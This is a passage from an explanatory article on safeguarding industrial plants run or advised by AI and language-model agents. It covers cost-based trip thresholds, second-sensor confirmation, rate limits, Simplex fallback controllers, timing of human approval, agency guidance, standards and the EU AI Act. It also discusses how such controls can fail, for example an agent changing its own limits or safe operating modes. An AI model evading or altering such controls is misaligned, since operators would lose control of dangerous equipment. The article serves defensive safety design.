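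The rule checks give further protection because they do not accept the language model's diagnosis as evidence. Evidence has to come from a trusted log, which includes the current measurements and makes later changes to an entry detectable. As with cryptographic checks on messages, this does not help if the reading was already false when it was logged. The system also treats facts from the knowledge database as trusted, so plants need to control who can edit it.

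### Advising and acting

Some commercial products use AI agents only to advise. In September 2026 ControlRooms announced a system with four agents for chemical and energy plants. According to its press release, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online), the agents detect unusual behaviour, suggest solutions, record operators' observations and write summaries for the next shift. The release describes no agent that operates equipment. The company says the product is running at more than 30 plants but does not report how often the advice is wrong.

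The systems that act are research prototypes. *OperAItor* sends commands to a simulated plant, the system in the 2025 study controlled two small heaters, and the Stuttgart researchers ran their laboratory production line under continuous human supervision. Xia concludes that such systems should work as assistants whose decisions people can review and override. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise suggest that agents could start as advisers on non-critical matters before controlling anything directly.

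Human approval lets an operator reject an invented component or an obviously bad plan. It is a weaker safeguard against a false reading, because an operator asked to approve further filling of the example tank would see the same 60% as the agent. Approval adds real protection in that case only if the operator also checks an independent measurement, such as a separate gauge or the total flow into the tank.

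## Limiting the harm a false reading can do

Checking a separate gauge catches many false readings, but some will get past every check. So designers must also decide how much evidence the equipment needs before it acts, and how much damage it can do when that evidence is wrong.

### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose that a reading has crossed a trip threshold, and p is the probability that the danger is real. Tripping a safe plant costs C_false, and failing to trip a dangerous one costs C_miss. The average cost of tripping is (1 − p) × C_false, and the average cost of not tripping is p × C_miss. Tripping is the cheaper choice when:

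p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless shutdown costs $1 million and a missed event costs $100 million, the plant should trip whenever p is above about 1%. A trip that is right only 9% of the time, as in the earlier example, is justified because ignoring it would cost about $9 million on average, while obeying it would cost about $0.9 million. But if the shutdown itself can cost $50 million, perhaps because material hardens inside the equipment, the threshold rises to 33% and the same trip does more harm than good.

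The formula assumes that a trip prevents all the damage. If it prevents only a share e, the threshold probability for tripping rises to C_false ÷ (C_false + e × C_miss). If a trip prevents half the damage, for example, the threshold is 2% instead of 1%. If e is zero, no probability justifies a trip. NERC made essentially this argument after the Canyon 2 fire, pointing out that a voltage spike does its damage before the inverter's breaker can open.

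C_false should include the harm to everyone other than the owner. A solar farm that disconnects needlessly loses little income, but when many did so in Spain, the grid collapsed within seconds. An owner who counts only the farm's losses will set a threshold that is too sensitive for the grid.

Engineers rarely know p or the losses precisely, especially when a missed event could kill people, but often they don't need to. In the first example, tripping remains the right choice unless the estimate of 9% is about nine times too high.

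### Starting with a cheap, reversible step

Because the bar depends on the cost of acting needlessly, a cheap action can start on weak evidence. With a missed event at $100 million, and assuming that each action would prevent it:

| Action | Cost if needless | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the feed for an hour | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| Shut down in the normal way | $1 million | 1% |
| Emergency shutdown that damages equipment | $50 million | 33% |

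A small step often only slows the danger, but this leaves time to gather evidence for a larger step. For example, halving the inflow to the fuel tank doubles the time until it overflows.

An automatic step can take much longer to reverse than to carry out. The data centres in Virginia switched to backup power almost instantly, but many stayed off the grid for hours because someone had to reconnect them by hand. Even a small step can be dangerous, such as reducing the feed to a reactor when the feed helps to cool it. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance which steps are safe.

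### Confirming with a different measurement

When a needless trip is expensive, a second measurement can supply the missing evidence. At 9%, there is one real alarm for every ten false ones. Suppose that the second measurement confirms 95% of real emergencies and only 1% of false alarms:

odds of real danger after confirmation = (1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.01) = 9.5 to 1

The probability that the alarm is real is then about 90%, well above the 33% threshold. A second sensor of the same type is less useful because the same cause can make both fail. If it confirms half of the false alarms, the probability rises only to 16%. On the fuel tank, a radar gauge or the total measured inflow would confirm a pressure-based level reading better than another pressure sensor would.

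The next table gives the average cost of 11 alarms, of which one is real.

| Rule | Needless trip costs $1 million | Needless trip costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Always trip | $10 million | $500 million |
| Never trip | $100 million | $100 million |
| Trip only if the second measurement agrees | $5.1 million | $10 million |

Confirmation lowers the cost in both cases, but in the left-hand column most of the remaining cost comes from real emergencies that the second measurement misses. If it missed more than about 10% of them, tripping on the first reading alone would be cheaper. The table leaves out the time that confirmation takes, which matters when the danger develops quickly.

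### Limits on how far and how fast

An automatic system that acts on a false reading does less harm if it can make only small, slow changes. The most it can change before someone notices is:

largest change = permitted rate × time until an independent check

Suppose a language-model agent is allowed to raise a tank's level setpoint by up to 10 centimetres an hour, and a technician measures the level with a dipstick every four hours. A false reading can then lead the agent to raise the setpoint by at most 40 centimetres between checks. The agent also needs a fixed maximum setpoint, because small steps add up if the dipstick check is late or careless.

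This limit restricts the agent but not the ordinary controller below it. If the level sensor sticks at 5.0 metres, that controller keeps filling the tank even though nobody has changed the setpoint. At 2 centimetres a minute, the level would rise by 4.8 metres in four hours, so the tank still needs an independent high-level switch.

Limits should also not restrict movement in the protective direction. A rule that slows every movement of the inlet valve would delay its closing in a real emergency, so the rule should apply only to opening it. Some equipment, such as a generator on a power grid, has no direction that is always safe.

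These limits give little protection if the agent can change them. They belong in a separate controller that the agent cannot reprogram, and trips belong in a safety system with its own sensors. Separate hardware is not enough by itself. In the Triton attack, the attackers reached the safety controllers over the network and loaded new programs onto them.

### A simple controller that can take over

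The Simplex architecture applies this separation to control. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a high-performance but unverified controller runs the system, and a verified safety controller can override its unsafe actions. "Verified" means that engineers have shown that this simple controller keeps the plant within its limits from any state in a defined region, so it has to take over before the plant leaves that region.

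On the fuel tank, the complex controller might be a neural network that schedules filling around deliveries and electricity prices. The simple controller only closes the inlet valve. If the level rises by at most 2 centimetres a minute and the handover and valve closure take up to five minutes, it can rise another 10 centimetres. With a safe limit of 9.5 metres, the handover has to begin at 9.4 metres, and this works whether or not anyone understands the neural network's weights.

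The guarantee depends on the level reading, which the engineers assumed was accurate when they verified the simple controller. If the sensor reads 50 centimetres low, the controller still works as verified, but the handover begins at a true level of 9.9 metres and the fuel reaches the top of the tank. Like a trip threshold, the handover level needs a margin for measurement error, and an allowance of 50 centimetres lowers it to 8.9 metres. No practical allowance covers a sensor that has stuck or come loose, so the simple controller needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type.

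If the simple controller can keep the plant running, an unnecessary handover only loses the plant some efficiency. Under the cost rule, the controller can then take over on slight evidence, such as a disagreement between two sensors. If it can only shut the plant down, it needs stronger evidence to take over.

Simplex differs from the validator in the agent designs described earlier. The validator tests a proposal before the plant carries it out, but it may start from the same false reading as the agent. Simplex has the same weakness if both of its controllers share a sensor. Yu and colleagues say that how to adapt such methods to language models is an open question. One difficulty is that an agent that can change the plant's operating mode can also change which states are safe.

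### Whether a person has time to decide

Human approval is often the first safeguard that people propose for AI, but it works only if the answer arrives in time:

time available = distance to the limit ÷ speed of change

The tank's high-level alarm sounds at 8.5 metres. The level rises 2 centimetres a minute, so the operator has 50 minutes before it reaches the safe limit of 9.5 metres. At Tank 731, an operator closed the manual valves 31 minutes after the gas alarm. The same response time here would leave 19 minutes to spare. If the pump were four times as fast, the operator would have only 12.5 minutes, and a 31-minute response would mean the tank had been overflowing for about 12 minutes when the valve closed.

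For dangers that develop within seconds, the equipment has to act first. A person can then decide whether it is safe to restart.

Enough time does not guarantee a good decision. At the French refinery, staff let the pump run for more than two hours after a correct alarm. Operators can also have too many proposals to check. If an agent proposes 12 actions an hour and each takes five minutes to check properly, checking takes the operator's whole hour, and the operator will probably start approving proposals without checking them. Approval is more useful when designers reserve it for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse and let the agent make small changes within fixed limits.

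Designers must also choose what happens if nobody answers. The plant should stop if stopping is cheap and safe. If stopping is dangerous, the plant should switch to a fixed control mode that keeps conditions stable.

### What government agencies advise

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published advice on these questions in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand helped write it.

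Their strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators. They see more use for language models in business systems, where the models can work on data exported from the plant, and for smaller predictive models close to the equipment.

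CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access back in, so that the system doesn't become a route into the plant. This works well for AI that only advises, but AI that acts needs some return path, which should accept only a short list of commands.

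Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies advise setting performance and safety thresholds for this switch in advance. A performance threshold alone can miss a false reading, because a controller that keeps a false level reading on target seems to be working perfectly.

The agencies also want owners to know how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. They don't give an acceptable ratio, but owners can calculate one from the cost rule. If a needless shutdown costs $1 million and a missed event costs $100 million, it can be worth acting on alarms even when there are up to about 100 false ones for each real one. If the shutdown costs $50 million, the limit drops to two.

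Two recommendations in the agencies' voluntary guidance need more caution. The agencies advise continuously updating models with new plant data, which is risky if a sensor is drifting, because the model can learn the error. They also expect that anomaly detection can replace fixed safety thresholds in software as a plant's processes mature. The SWaT tests showed that such detectors can become unreliable when a plant's normal readings shift, so a plant should keep a fixed trip on a separate sensor whatever detector it adds.

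### The case for AI-assisted recovery

Researchers who build language-model agents for plants accept many of these restrictions. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues still handle the faults that designers anticipated with conventional methods, whose responses are certified and predictable. They reserve the agent for the remaining faults, where it could help operators avoid a shutdown. Under the cost rule, a good recovery avoids C_false.

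Vyas and colleagues would keep existing trips and safety systems above the agent. They advise against using a language model when existing rules already cover the problem or when only a few faults are possible. The provider of a cloud-based model can change it without notice, a problem that ordinary controllers do not have. They therefore recommend fixing and recording the model version, and replaying a set of recorded faults after every update before the new version goes into use. A log should keep each proposal with the information behind it, the validator's result and the outcome.

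The two positions are closer than the agencies' warning suggests, but they may differ over what counts as a safety decision. An agent that proposes to keep a faulty plant running is also judging that a shutdown is unnecessary. If that judgment is wrong and nothing else intervenes, the plant will not shut down when it needs to (a missed demand).

With the costs from the first example, continuing makes sense only if the chance of a disaster is below about 1%. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 independent test runs without a dangerous failure:

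0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Vyas and colleagues ran their reactor experiment only 30 times per model, far too few to settle the question. They write that current language-model tools cannot yet be deployed to handle faults in safety-critical plants.

Results from different research groups are also hard to compare. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for describing and evaluating the actions that language models recommend. It demonstrates the format in two settings, but there is not yet a comparison across independent plants and vendors. The evidence so far supports using agents as advisers, or testing them where an independent safety system would catch a bad recovery, but it does not support letting an agent overrule a trip.

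### Technical standards

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, separates ordinary control from safety instrumented systems. Its second edition dates from 2016, before large language models, but the separation still applies when the ordinary controller is an AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives more specific guidance. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A separate high-level switch on a tank run by a learned controller is an example of the second. The technical report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

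Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing safety standards. According to ISO/IEC, part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### European law

The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including some safety components. These duties include requirements for training data quality, technical documentation and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

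| High-risk AI system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

In the AI Act, critical infrastructure means digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on the list, though AI in their equipment may fall under the product rules. Machinery is a partial exception, because the 2026 regulation removed it from the products to which the Act's detailed requirements apply directly.

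A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or user assistance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A learned controller designed to fill a tank as cheaply as possible could cause a spill if it acts on a false reading. The owner could argue that an independent trip removes the danger, and a regulator could answer that the trip may fail.

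Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, an AI system in critical infrastructure would count as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. This excludes systems that only inform, optimise or provide cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the test a "narrow gateway". The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that only advises operators would probably fall outside this category, even though an operator who trusts its advice could act on the same false reading.

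Systems already in use before the rules apply are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which may be hard to determine for a controller that keeps retraining on plant data. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Companies can show compliance most easily by following harmonised European standards, because a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then only one such standard had appeared, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development.
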